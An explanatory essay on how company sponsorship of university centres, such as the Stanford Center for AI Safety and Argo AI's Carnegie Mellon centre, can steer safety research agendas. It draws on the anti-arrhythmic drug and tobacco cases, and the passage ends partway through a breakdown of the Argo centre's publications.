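# Company-funded university centres and the direction of AI safety research

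## What a sponsor-funded university centre is and who decides what in it

A sponsor-funded university centre is a named research unit inside a university that gets most or all of its research budget from one company, the sponsor, or from a very small group of companies. The university employs the professors and awards the degrees, and the sponsor contributes money or support in kind. The centre often studies what harm the sponsor's product does or how to make it safer. Tobacco, energy and car companies have paid for such academic research, and AI companies now do so too. The funding may affect which problems researchers take up, what they publish, and what happens to the work when the payments end.

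Universities and companies have worked together in this way for decades. A Carnegie Mellon University study estimated that by about 1990 there were more than 1,000 university-industry research centres on over 200 US campuses, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Corporate Research Funds Put Universities in Bind*. Richard Florida, a co-author of the study, thought universities were giving industry more influence over the direction of research to make up for shrinking state and federal support. The estimate covers cooperative centres in general, so it doesn't show how many relied on a single company.

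AI safety research is work to find, measure and reduce harm from AI systems. The problems it covers range from a self-driving car failing to detect a pedestrian to developers losing control of an advanced model. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, a unit of Stanford's School of Engineering, divides the field into five areas: autonomous systems such as cars and aircraft, mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended, the safety of the large general models behind chatbots, human oversight, and governance. A few companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make some of the most capable general models. These companies do a good deal of safety research themselves. They also own the systems that outside researchers most want to examine, so they can sponsor a university with access to those systems as well as money.

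### What sets such a centre apart

A research grant pays for one project, usually in one professor's laboratory, and ends when the project does. A centre has a director, a staff and a programme that runs across many projects, so a company that funds a centre is funding an organisation that repeatedly chooses what to study next.

An endowed chair is a sum that the university invests, using the returns to pay for one professor's post. The donor has already handed over the money, so there is no funding to renew. The donor also does not necessarily get a say in the appointment. Under Harvard's 2020 gift policy, endowing a chair does not give the donor the power to choose who holds it, according to Harvard Magazine's *New Harvard gift policy and more* (2020).

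A company's own laboratory on campus may share a building with professors, but the company employs the researchers, so it decides what they work on and what they can release. A consortium pools money from several companies. It differs from a sponsor-funded centre only in how much of its money comes from a single company, and a consortium with two members can still depend almost entirely on the larger contributor.

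Charities also fund centres. Like a company, a foundation can provide most of a centre's budget, and it may hold firm views about which dangers of AI deserve attention. But it normally has no product whose sales or regulation the findings could affect.

### The legal forms of support

Companies support university centres mainly through gifts, sponsored research agreements, affiliates programmes and in-kind contributions. A sponsor may ask for different things under each, and Stanford publishes its rules in unusual detail.

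Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, last revised in 2022) defines a gift as a contribution from a donor who expects nothing significant in return beyond recognition and the use of the money as the donor wished. A donor may restrict a gift to a purpose, and Stanford then has to spend it on that purpose or get the donor's approval for a change. The donor has no right to inventions, data or line-by-line accounts, though Stanford may send progress reports. The university's template for company gifts, *Other Support Conditions of Gift Letter* (2025), has a blank for the purpose and a clause in which the donor accepts that the gift brings no "real or perceived influence over the structure, process, content, or results of research". The two are more compatible than they seem. A truck maker can give a million dollars for research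 on the safety of self-driving trucks, and so rule out spending it on chatbot research, without influencing the method or conclusions of anyone's work.

A sponsored research agreement is a contract for defined work. It normally includes a statement of work, a budget and a term, and the sponsor can ask for technical reports, regular financial reports and the return of unspent money. Such contracts typically involve one company and one professor's laboratory, and the company usually gets an option to license any resulting inventions, according to Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs FAQs*. The sponsor can also negotiate over publication in the contract.

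Whether a payment is a gift or a sponsored award depends on its terms, not on what the funder calls it. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) always counts money as a sponsored award if the work involves testing proprietary software that the funder supplies, if the funder gets rights to the university's inventions, or if the funder directs how results reach the public. Under the first condition, a frontier lab could not use a gift to pay a University of California campus to evaluate an unreleased model that the lab supplied. The university notes that companies sometimes call money a gift and then require deliverables. Both sides have a financial motive to classify money as a gift. Stanford, for example, takes an infrastructure charge of 8% from most gifts and affiliate fees, but applies its full overhead rate to sponsored projects. The University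 of California forbids its staff to misclassify money to avoid such charges.

In an affiliates programme, companies pay a yearly fee for contact with a group of professors and their students. Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982), last revised in 2019, distinguishes these programmes from gifts and contracts. The fees are unrestricted income. Members get no work plan, promised reports or special rights to inventions, and the programme must make its results available to members and the public. Each programme needs at least two corporate members and two professors. Companies may suggest research, but the faculty choose the topics and the participants. A member can pay extra and ask that the money support a particular research area or a named professor, but the programme's director decides how to use it.

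Programmes differ widely within those rules. In 2019 Stanford had 68 of them, with yearly fees from $15,000 to $500,000, according to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019). The student newspaper found that the university's Natural Gas Initiative gave companies paying $250,000 a year a permanent seat on its governance board, which helped set research priorities and recommended projects for seed money. Companies paying $35,000 got access to research and to informal laboratory meetings.

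In-kind support is computing power, model access, data or staff time provided instead of cash. The University of California defines support as money or other resources, so it puts a donation of computing credits through the same classification as a cheque. A loan raises further problems because the company still owns what it lends and can take it back.

### Five decisions

Whatever the legal form, a sponsor can affect the research only through decisions that somebody makes. Five matter most:

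- which questions the centre studies
- whom it hires, from the director down to doctoral students
- which data and AI models its researchers can use
- what it publishes, and when
- whether the sponsor goes on paying

University rules cover the first four, some more firmly than others. At Stanford, only the faculty may choose the topics and participants in affiliates programmes. Stanford's rule on data treats a confidentiality agreement as inappropriate if the secret material is so central that a colleague without access could not participate fully in the intellectual work. A project built around a frontier lab's unreleased model would be hard to reconcile with that rule unless the lab gave the whole research group access. The affiliates policy on publication is that results go to both members and non-members.

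The sponsor alone decides whether to renew its funding. A university can ask for a commitment of several years, but it cannot make a company pay again once the term is over, and Stanford's policy does not require a departing member to give a reason. The people who make the other four decisions know this, and how much it influences them depends largely on how much of the budget the centre would lose.

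### Budget share as a measure of dependence

The simplest measure of a centre's dependence on a funder is the share of its budget that the funder supplies. A hypothetical centre that spends $2 million a year might employ ten researchers at a full cost of $200,000 each. If a company that supplies 10% of the budget leaves, the director loses one post or persuades the other funders to give about 11% more. If the company supplies 90%, its departure removes the funding for nine posts, and the other funders would have to give ten times as much to replace it. They would almost certainly not do so, and the centre would in effect close.

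If a payer with share *s* of the budget leaves, the others must raise their contributions by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep the budget level. That is 11% for a share of one tenth, 100% for a half and 900% for nine tenths, so dependence on a payer grows much faster than the payer's share.

The same numbers matter for choices made while the sponsor is still paying. Suppose the director is considering a study that might embarrass the company, and guesses there is a one in ten chance that the company would leave over it. The expected loss is $20,000 a year if the company pays 10% of the budget, and $180,000, nearly the cost of one researcher, if it pays 90%. The director can make this calculation without anyone at the company having said anything.

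Budget share can understate a company's influence, though. Industry's power over academic agendas might exceed its share of the funding if company money were the only new money available, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Does university-industry collaboration adversely affect university research?*. Suppose government grants tie up $1.7 million of the invented centre's budget in work already agreed, a company gives $200,000 without conditions, and another $100,000 of unrestricted money comes from elsewhere. The company then supplies a tenth of the budget but two thirds of the money the director can put into a new question.

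The measure also treats payers as independent, although nine companies from one industry may share the same worries and cut their spending in the same bad year. It leaves out anything that doesn't pass through the accounts, such as borrowed models or professors' second jobs. For example, one faculty affiliate of the Stanford Center for AI Safety also holds a research post at Nvidia, a chip maker that is not on the centre's list of sponsors.

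### What the Stanford Center for AI Safety offers its members

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a useful case because it has put its terms in writing more than once. Its *Affiliates Program* (2024) sets out two membership levels. Its *Executive Overview* for prospective partners, updated in February 2026, lists three.

| Terms | Level | Yearly fee | Role in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Associate | $100,000 | Full access to research, faculty and students |
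| 2024 | Core | $300,000 | Help in defining the research agenda and a flagship project; place on the Board of Advisors |
| 2026 | Supporter | $50,000 | None listed; events and logo display |
| 2026 | Associate | $150,000 | Engagement with one research theme |
| 2026 | Strategic | $300,000 | Engagement with two themes; support for named research or scholars; work with faculty to define flagship projects |

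The top fee has not changed, but the 2026 list of benefits replaces a seat on an advisory board with research themes, allotted according to fee. The centre also sells membership more bluntly, advertising "direct influence on research direction" and flagship projects that address the member's most pressing AI safety problems. It tells companies that association with Stanford's safety research signals to regulators, customers and the public that they are committed to responsible AI. Associate and Strategic members can send a visiting scholar for a further $75,000, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's public web page, *Industry Affiliates Program*. In 2024 the centre expected Core members to stay for at least three years. It now describes three years as the desired commitment, with renewal every year.

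The full terms suggest that $300,000 buys less influence over the agenda than the pitch alone implies. The 2024 paper placed the programme under Stanford's affiliates policy, including the faculty's freedom to choose their own topics and methods. The 2026 terms commit the centre to sharing all results of member-funded research publicly and releasing its software as open source. Members can ask for extra money to go to a particular research area or professor, but the programme director decides the allocation. A sales document is also weak evidence of how the centre works in practice, since its writers have every reason to make membership sound influential. The papers do show that the centre regards a say in research direction as something companies want and will pay for. They contain no example of the faculty turning down a member's suggestion, or adopting one they would otherwise have passed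 over.

The centre also has several funders. In February 2026 it listed Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the consultancy Accenture as Core members, the older name for that tier, and a third company, NRI, as an Associate. Its sponsors included DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US National Science Foundation. It listed Ford, Siemens, GE Global Research, IBM and two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, as additional sponsors. No frontier lab was on the list. If the three members paid the 2026 prices, their fees came to $750,000 a year, with Torc and Accenture each paying 40%. Each member's share of the whole budget must be smaller, because the centre also receives government grants and other gifts, but the membership papers give no total. On this evidence the centre is closer to a consortium with mixed funding than to a sponsor-funded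 centre in the strict sense, and it shows what companies can ask for even when no single one of them could close the centre by leaving.

A purer example on the same campus is the SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research, which bears one car maker's name and works on vehicle safety, self-driving cars and robots. The Stanford AI Lab describes the centre on its *Affiliates* page, which also offers membership in the laboratory's own programme for $250,000 a year.

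### Stanford HAI's claim of independence

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) is a larger body that Stanford founded in 2019 to study AI and its effects on society. In October of that year, its co-director John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost, wrote in HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019), "No outside entities set our research agenda or determine its outcome or dissemination." He said HAI would welcome advice from donors and non-donors but make its own decisions on employment, policy recommendations and events. To avoid depending on a single funder, it would seek money from five sources: federal grants, foundations, individuals, corporate gifts and corporate research grants.

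HAI counts the Center for AI Safety among its own centres, so "no outside entities set our research agenda" and "direct influence on research direction" both come from within one institute. Both can be true, because a company may help to define one project while the faculty keep control of the agenda as a whole. But an agenda is made up of projects, and a faculty that accepts every reasonable suggestion from a paying member will end up with different projects from a faculty with no members.

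The institute's own programme for companies raises the same difficulty with larger sums. Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* (2025) describes a three-year membership that costs $5 million a year and gives a company a yearly fund of $1,155,000 for research and other activities across Stanford "aligned with our members' AI and ML [machine learning] priorities". The brochure carries an endorsement from Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, who writes of "participating Googlers". A little under a quarter of the fee is therefore meant to be spent in line with the member's priorities. The other $3.8 million or so comes with no such condition, and a defender of the scheme could fairly say that the company is subsidising a good deal of research it did not choose.

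HAI's accounts give a rough measure of how much it would depend on a single member. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows income of $36.2 million for the 2025 financial year. If a $5 million membership counted entirely as HAI income, it would supply about 14% of the total, and the other payers could replace it by giving 16% more. Losing that member would hurt HAI, but HAI would survive. The member's share is larger for research money alone, since its $1,155,000 fund equals about a fifth of the $5.66 million that HAI awarded in research grants that year.

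Sponsored research brought in only $1.4 million, or 4% of the income, and endowment payouts brought in $4.6 million. The remaining $30.3 million is listed as "gifts and other income", without separating companies from foundations and individuals, so the accounts do not show whether HAI achieved the spread of funding it promised in 2019. In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with its Data Science initiative (Stanford HAI, *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute*, 2026). The combined institute keeps the HAI name, but any one company's share of its budget will have to be recalculated.

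## How a sponsor can steer research without changing anyone's mind

Stanford's rules leave the choice of research topics to the faculty, which guards against a company picking the projects itself. But a company can change a research agenda (the questions a field works on and the share of effort each gets) without picking projects or requiring anyone to fake a result or change an opinion. It can pay researchers who already work in ways that suit it, or pay for good research on something other than its product. Researchers may also guess what the company would fund and plan accordingly.

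### Four routes to a different agenda

A hypothetical self-driving car company sponsors a university road safety centre after several of its cars hit pedestrians. The company could choose projects directly, for instance by commissioning the centre to test a new sensor at night.

A company could also steer research by choosing which researchers to fund, which is called industrial selection. Suppose one professor tests cars in simulated streets, another studies police reports of real crashes, and the company's cars look safer in the simulations. The company funds the first professor and doesn't interfere with either one's work.

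Or the company could pay for research on pedestrians who look at their phones while crossing the road. Such research might be sound and even save lives, but it would be industrial distraction, because it would draw attention away from the cars. Real car manufacturers have resisted safety regulation by shifting blame to drivers and pedestrians, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025).

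A doctoral student who would like to work on crash reports might see that the funding goes to simulation and write a thesis on that instead. This can happen without anyone at the company speaking to the student or knowing that the student exists.

An investigator with dated proposals, contracts and earlier papers could tell these routes apart by checking whether researchers changed topic and who moved first.

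| Route | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Direct choice | The question appears in the company's letters or contract before it appears in the researcher's plans |
| Selection | Funded researchers keep the topics and methods they already had, and the company passes over people with other methods |
| Distraction | The company's money goes to other causes of the harm far more often than independent funders' money does |
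| Anticipation | Researchers change topic without any request, including some who never get the money |

The routes can combine. Distraction depends on the topic studied, so the company can achieve it by commissioning a study of phones or by finding a professor who already works on them. Anticipation is the hardest to detect, because a proposal that nobody wrote leaves no record. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own agendas, so asking them doesn't solve the problem.

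### Selection and the anti-arrhythmic drugs

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Holman and Bruner drew the idea of industrial selection from a disaster in heart medicine. Arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats, precede most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this in 1979, warned that the common drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether those patients survived.

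Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by how well it suppressed arrhythmias. This was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome doctors care about. Measuring it took days or weeks, whereas a survival study took years and cost far more.

Drug companies looking for academic partners approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. Manufacturers convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive", and another argued that Lown's system for grading patients was unsuitable for research. People with other views attended, but none gave a talk on how to measure whether the drugs worked. During the early 1980s, suppression became the default measure,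 even among researchers without company money.

After Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who still viewed the drugs favourably kept their funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth was not a hack, since the methods he advocated in 1986 were the ones he had used in 1978, before he worked with the industry.

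In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs, which doctors had prescribed widely, sharply increased patients' risk of dying. Estimates of the deaths run to tens or even hundreds of thousands. Several industry-funded researchers had leading roles in the trial, which suggests that the companies had not bought their opinions.

By the test above, this is selection, because the researchers were already using their methods before they received the money. Other researchers may also have learned what not to look for from seeing Winkle lose contracts. That would be anticipation, but Holman and Bruner's explanation doesn't depend on it.

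### The model step by step

A sceptic could still suspect that the money had unconsciously swayed the people who took it. Holman and Bruner therefore simulated a research community in which it could not. They started from a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which researchers learn from their own experiments and from each other's. Their version has 20 researchers and two options: no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. It runs as follows:

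1. Each researcher runs trials of whichever option they currently think is better. Their starting output varies between 50 and 100 trials a round.
2. Each researcher's method has a built-in slant. The computer draws the success rates that the method will record from a normal distribution around the true rates, so some methods make the drug look better than no treatment.
3. Researchers update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They count their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
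4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer arrives with random beliefs and learns a method from someone already in the field. The chance of learning it from researcher *k* is *k*'s output divided by the total output of the possible teachers.
5. A sponsor pays for extra trials, 20 or 100 a round, by anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate more than three percentage points above the truth.

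The sponsor's money lets some researchers do more work without changing any researcher's beliefs or methods. Their colleagues then see more of their results, and more newcomers train with them.

Even without a sponsor, more varied methods made the community less likely to settle on the better option, because some of those methods favoured the drug. Sponsorship reduced the chance of a correct consensus further, and larger payments reduced it more than smaller ones. If everyone used the same method, the sponsor had nobody to select, so sponsorship had no effect.

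Holman and Bruner then added a public funder. When it supported everyone who ran more than a set number of trials, including trials the sponsor had paid for, the community did worse. Researchers with a slant towards the drug received money from the sponsor, and their extra output then attracted public money too. The community did much better when the public funder ignored sponsor-paid trials in judging applicants. This undermines the common advice to balance company money with public grants. Many of the industry-funded heart researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

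The simulation shows that selection could be enough to mislead an honest field, but not how often that happens. It also leaves out the possibility that researchers will ask why their methods disagree, or set up a better trial to settle the matter, as real cardiologists eventually did.

### A worked example

A simple example without the experiments shows how selection works. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 50 using approach X and 50 using approach Y, and each produces one unit of work in a generation. A sponsor that likes X doubles the output of everyone who uses it, so X produces 100 units and Y produces 50. If the next 100 researchers divide between the approaches in proportion to output, 67 of them take up X. If the sponsor doubles their output as well, 80 researchers use X in the following generation and 89 in the one after that.

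If *x* is the share of researchers using X, the share in the next generation is 2*x*/(1 + *x*). The ratio of X to Y doubles each generation, so a share that starts at 1/2 rises to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. No researcher in the example switches approach, and the result is the same whether X is better or worse than Y.

The example assumes that the sponsor keeps doubling the output of X research, so its bill rises as X spreads. With a fixed budget that pays for 50 extra units in each generation, X's share would reach 67%, 78% and then 85%. X would still take over eventually, but more slowly.

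How newcomers choose matters more. If they ignored output and split evenly, X's share would stay at half however much the sponsor spent, and if only half of them did so while the rest followed output, it would level off at about 64%. Universities have some control over this because they decide whom to hire and could give less weight to the number of papers.

A second funder that put the same amount into Y would cancel the effect. One that rewarded high output would make the effect worse, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation. If that funder gave an extra unit to everyone already producing two, X users would produce three times as much as Y users, and X's share would go from 1/2 to 3/4, then 9/10, then 27/28.

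A decisive test of X against Y could also stop the process, if somebody paid for it and newcomers took notice. The sponsor's departure would not reverse the shift that had already happened. When output per person is equal, each approach keeps its current share, so a field at 8/9 when the sponsor left would stay there.

### Tobacco and the uses of distraction

In the early 1950s, studies linking smoking to lung cancer reached the American public, and cigarette sales fell. John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded the chief executives of the biggest tobacco companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The aim was to draw more attention to scientists who doubted the link.

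In 1954 tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. They accepted people's health as "a basic responsibility" and promised to cooperate with those who protected it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes this history in comparing tobacco and technology companies. The tobacco companies also set up a research committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1964, whose stated purpose was to fund independent scientists studying tobacco and health. The CTR was an industry grant-making body, not a university centre, but its money went to scientists at Harvard, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and most other major American research universities.

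By 1986 the CTR had reported spending more than $130 million and supporting nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla say most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, but they do not give an exact share, which would depend on what counts as related. The companies maintained at trial that they had kept the promises in the Frank Statement. Their witness Harmon McAllister, the CTR's last scientific director, gave the most detailed defence of its record, in Philip Morris USA's *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. He counted nearly 1,200 grantees and about 6,400 papers, more than half of which also acknowledged government agencies or public health organisations. Seven grantees later won Nobel prizes.

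McAllister described the work of all seven prizewinners, and most of it concerned how cells become cancerous or dispose of unwanted proteins. He mentioned smoking in connection with only one of them, Ferid Murad, who studied a signalling molecule in the heart and blood vessels. A cancer charity might have paid for any of these projects. But the companies had told the public they were investigating cigarettes, and excellent research on cell biology could go on for decades without smokers learning anything about the risk.

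Other projects offered rival explanations for disease. Abdalla and Abdalla write that the CTR funded research that might shift the blame for lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping birds as pets. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* reports that industry research bodies also promoted work on air pollution and "sick buildings". Tobacco companies publicised research linking asbestos to lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so the tactic is hard to object to one study at a time.

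#### Who chose the projects

The CTR had more than one way of choosing what to fund. McAllister testified that a board of scientists ranked applications for its ordinary grants by secret ballot, much as NIH panels do. He had worked for the CTR for 21 years and was testifying for the companies, but a critical article, *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* (Warner, 1991), also describes independent scientists reviewing and selecting the grants.

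Lawyers had a much larger role in a separate stream called CTR Special Projects. In its case against the companies, the US government alleged that lawyers recommended which of these projects to approve and then administered them (US Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003)). Confidential papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, suggest a similar role for lawyers. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an analysis of those papers in *JAMA*, concluded that scientific merit mattered little in the selection of outside projects. The industry used the results to generate good publicity, deflect attention from the dangers of tobacco and influence policymakers, sometimes secretly.

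Gladys Kessler, the judge in the government's case, discussed the Special Projects under the heading of joint research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers. In Kessler (2006), *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, she found that the companies had devised a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. Abdalla and Abdalla go further and say that lawyers usually controlled the CTR's funding, a description that fits the Special Projects better than the ordinary grants.

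So the tobacco companies used at least two of the four routes. The Special Projects were an example of direct choice. The ordinary grants look more like distraction, and a survey of the grantees supports this reading. *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) reported that the vast majority believed smoking causes a wide range of serious diseases. According to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, 93% strongly believed that it caused most lung cancer deaths. This suggests that the CTR wasn't selecting grantees for their doubts about smoking. The industry didn't need them to share its views if their projects had little to do with cigarettes.

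The tobacco industry could benefit from the Council for Tobacco Research's grants whatever the research found. At a product liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

In the 1970s the CTR did pay for large experiments in which animals inhaled smoke, to test whether smoking caused particular lung cancers. Most of its contract research involved preparing or running these experiments. McAllister explained that the idea for a grant usually comes from the scientist and the idea for a contract from the funder, so a sponsor that chooses research directly can also have an awkward question studied.

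### Evidence from other industries

The broadest evidence on agendas comes from a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney. They searched three databases for studies, published up to September 2017, of how corporate sponsorship affects the choice of research questions in any field. They left out studies that looked only at methods, results or conclusions. The search found 36 articles, as the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) reports:

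- 19 compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour products, processes or activities they can sell
- 7 analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and described strategies for reshaping whole fields
- 10 used surveys or interviews to ask researchers about their experience

The three groups of evidence support different conclusions. The comparisons of topics show a pattern across industries. Drug makers fund research on drugs, and food companies fund research on single nutrients they can add to products. But a comparison at one point in time can't show whether funding changed what researchers studied or went to people already studying those topics. The internal documents show intent, but only for industries whose documents have become public. The European Environment Agency notes that lawsuits exposed the tobacco industry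 to a degree of scrutiny that most other industries have not faced. In the surveys and interviews, researchers generally recognised that sponsorship could influence their priorities. They disagreed about what role industry should have, and those who accepted its money tended to be less worried about it.

A separate study by Fabbri and colleagues tried to measure distraction in food research. About 40% of the company-sponsored projects concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. These figures cover only Coca-Cola and the Mars Center for Cocoa Health Science, because no other funders published enough detail to analyse. The gap could reflect companies drawing attention away from their products, but exercise also matters to health. To show distraction, one would want the same percentages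 for research that no food company paid for.

Researchers also disagree about whether working with industry changes university agendas overall. Some studies have found a bias towards companies' needs, and others have found no significant shift. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, surveys and case studies. The seven document studies show that companies have deliberately tried to steer whole fields, but it is much less certain how far sponsorship moves a typical field.

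### Technology companies

Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply this history to social media, search engines and AI. They argue that technology companies are already distorting research on their products, and that they rarely commit fraud or break the law to do it.

A company can steer research internally in several ways. It can bury studies that find harm and publish those that find benefits. It can also design a study so that harm is hard to detect, for example by asking people to give up social media for a few weeks when the suspected damage builds up over years.

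Companies also influence university research by funding researchers selectively, which allows both selection and distraction, and by restricting the data that independent researchers need. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe "performative collaboration", in which a company works with chosen academics mainly to serve its own ends, and say that Meta has done this. Academics who get rare data and extra money can publish more in leading journals, and may later edit and review other people's work. This resembles the simulated community in Holman and Bruner's model, except that access to data, as well as money, raises some researchers' output.

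Their main example of distraction is shifting attention from a platform's design to its users' behaviour. In one study, Facebook argued that users did more than its algorithm to cause political polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter have all funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. Nudges may help, but research on them does not address the platform's design.

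The article is a Perspective that argues from selected cases, mostly from social media. It does not estimate how much of any field's agenda the companies have changed, and poor disclosure would make that difficult. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people listed on Meta's research blog as recipients of funding or fellowships, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company as a funder. People and publications are different units, so the gap does not measure concealment, and the four researchers attribute the missing disclosures more to lax norms than to deceit. They do not want to separate universities from industry altogether, because collaboration can give academics data they could not get elsewhere.

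### The objection that every funder selects

A defender of company money can fairly say that every funder chooses which research to support, so an objection to selection alone would apply to all research funding. Public agencies set priorities, charities have causes, and a scientist whose topic is out of fashion may get nothing from either. Government involvement can also draw research away from normal academic practice, according to a review summarised in ESWI's *How governments influence public health research*.

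Industry can influence public agencies too. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the US National Institute of Dental Research worked with the sugar industry while planning a programme against tooth decay. At about the same time, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan research on a less hazardous cigarette. The cancer institute had sensible reasons, since the companies knew the product and would have to make any safer version. But both programmes concentrated on making a harmful product less harmful.

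The seller is different because it stands to lose money if the answer goes one way. Individual scientists have interests too, such as a favourite theory or a reputation to protect, but these differ from person to person and partly cancel out. Company money acts as a "megaphone" for whichever interests match the sponsor's, according to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*. In Holman and Bruner's model, the biases in scientists' methods are random until the sponsor amplifies those that favour it. A public funder could do the same damage if it had a stake in the result. For example, a defence ministry that pays for safety tests of its own weapons has much the same conflict as a car maker that pays for safety tests of its own cars.

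A technology company often controls the evidence as well. Researchers may need a company's data to study its platform, or a frontier lab's permission to study its unreleased model, whereas they could compare smokers with non-smokers without a tobacco company's permission.

Even so, a company sometimes wants accurate research on its product's faults. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that asbestos and fossil fuel companies hid what they knew about harms they could not remove without giving up their profits. A company that can afford to fix a fault has good reason to find it. A self-driving car company loses money and public trust when its cars hit people, so it may want the best available research on detecting pedestrians. But it has much less reason to pay for a study of whether its cars should be on city streets yet.

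## What self-driving car companies paid universities to study

If self-driving car companies mainly want research that makes their cars drive better, the work of the university centres they fund should reflect that. In 2019 Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up developing self-driving technology for Ford, funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre's list of publications shows which safety problems it worked on.

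### The parts of the safety problem

Making a self-driving car safe involves at least five kinds of work:

- perception, which means detecting people, vehicles and other objects with cameras and with lidar, a sensor that measures distance using laser light
- prediction and planning, or forecasting what other road users will do and choosing the car's path
- assurance, or producing evidence that the whole car is safe enough for a particular use
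- research on safety drivers, the people who sit at the wheel during tests and are supposed to take over when something goes wrong
- rules for testing on public roads, where the people nearby never agreed to take part

In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, as Digital Trends reported. Her death raised questions about the car's perception, the safety driver's attention and the state's testing rules.

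Research on perception and planning makes a car perform better, while assurance research studies how to tell whether it performs well enough. If engineers halve the number of pedestrians that a detector misses, the car is probably safer, but they still don't know how often it will hit someone. That also depends on how the car brakes, how often people step out in front of it, and whether the detector misses a person for a tenth of a second or for five seconds.

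Testing whether a self-driving car is safe by driving it and counting the crashes takes a very long time. If a car causes *r* deaths per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*, so a company needs about 3/*r* miles without a death to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*. There is very roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show that its cars do better, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 30 years if each drove 100,000 miles a year. The company might have to start again after a major software update.

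Researchers have therefore looked for other kinds of evidence. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) noted that no method was universally agreed, and that most studies relied on miles driven or on random scenarios in simulation. They instead trained simulated road users to provoke dangerous behaviour. Another approach is a safety case, a structured argument linking claims about a system's safety to supporting evidence. A British specification, PAS 1881, sets requirements for safety cases in public trials, according to Computer Weekly's *Project Endeavour concludes with autonomous vehicle passenger rides in London*.

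### What Argo AI paid for at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon and Argo announced their centre on 24 June 2019. Argo promised $15 million over five years for research on "advanced perception and next-generation decision-making algorithms". Spice (2019), writing for the university in *Carnegie Mellon, Argo AI Form Center for Autonomous Vehicle Research*, explained that the aim was to help cars cope with conditions such as winter weather and construction zones. The planned topics included combining data from several sensors, simulating city streets, predicting behaviour and "robust validation of software". Researchers would publish their findings openly, and students would get access to Argo's vehicles and fleet data.

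Linder (2019) reported in *Argo AI to invest $15M in research lab at CMU* that the centre would also explore ethical questions raised by the commercial use of self-driving cars. Pittsburgh's mayor half-jokingly suggested that it hire philosophers.

Deva Ramanan, the professor who led the centre, was also Argo's machine learning lead. General Motors and Uber also paid for self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon outside the centre.

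The centre's publications appear on Carnegie Mellon University's *Capstone Projects* (2019), a web page that the university last changed in October 2022, the month Argo closed. It lists 46 papers from 2019 to 2022. Judging by their titles:

- 38 concern perception, mapping or general methods in computer vision and machine learning
- 5 concern planning or control, such as merging into traffic and crossing urban intersections
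- 2 concern forecasting
- 1 concerns validation, and deals with estimating how well a classifier recognises rare categories of object

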